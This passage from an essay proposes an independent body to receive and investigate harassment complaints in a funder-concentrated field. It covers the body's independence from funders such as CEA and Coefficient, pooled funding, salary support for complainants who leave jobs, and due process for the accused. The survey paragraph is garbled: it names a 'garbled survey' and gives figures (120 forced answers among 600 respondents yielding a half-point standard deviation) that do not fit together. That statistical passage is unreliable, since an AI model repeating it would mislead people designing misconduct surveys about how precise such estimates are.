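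That is still low, so a shared body should also accept ordinary complaints and be able to investigate on the basis of just one. It could cover conferences, shared offices and independent grantees as well as employers. Organisations would have to agree in advance to cooperate with its investigators, since otherwise it could do little more than receive complaints.

The same body could run a garbled survey of the whole field. If 600 people answered and 7.5 percent of them had experienced harassment, fixing the number of forced answers at 120 would give an estimate for those 600 with a standard deviation of about half a percentage point. The survey could also ask directly whether people had made a formal report, and to whom, but the answers would have to be compared carefully because some people might hide both the harassment and the report.

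A shared body should be independent of the main funders and of any large employer in the field. CEA's team has experience and many people trust it, but it belongs to an organisation with its own staff to protect. CEA also makes grants, and at least three of the 19 cases from 2021 involved advice to a grantmaker or funder. Such advice can keep money away from someone dangerous, but a person with a complaint then has to wonder what will reach the people who decide on her next grant. She would have less reason to worry if the body could pass on findings only with her consent and could never reveal that she had complained.

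An independent body needs money, and most of the available money comes from the funders it should be independent of. One solution is for many funders to contribute a fixed percentage of their giving for several years, with no right to withdraw over a particular case. Contributions of 0.2 percent would raise about $3.7 million, based on expected giving in 2026. An endowment would be safer still, given that Callisto closed while reports were still waiting for a match.

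Complainants also need support that doesn't depend on one grant. BlueDot takes an average of 12 days to decide on its career grants, so funders can make small grants quickly. A similar fund could pay several months' salary to people who leave a job because of misconduct, without asking their former employer for a reference. The fund should not require them to prove their case first, although it would need some check against abuse. Money would help the operations worker more than the grantee on a visa, who needs another organisation that can legally employ her. A few of the larger nonprofits could agree to consider hiring people in that position at short notice.

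Coefficient could do some of this sooner by changing its grant terms, as the National Science Foundation changed its contract in Antarctica. It could require larger grantees to use outside investigators when a complaint concerns a director, and forbid confidentiality clauses that hide misconduct. It should also say that it will not cut a grant merely because someone complained, so that colleagues have less reason to discourage a report.

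The same concentration makes mistakes very harmful to the accused. A funder that provides half of the field's money can nearly end someone's career by quietly declining to support them, and they may never learn why. Before a finding affects grants or jobs, the accused should know the substance of the allegation, have a chance to answer it, and be able to appeal to people who weren't involved in the first decision. Sometimes this will be impossible without identifying the complainant. The body could then still support her and keep her apart from the accused, but it shouldn't give funders a verdict.
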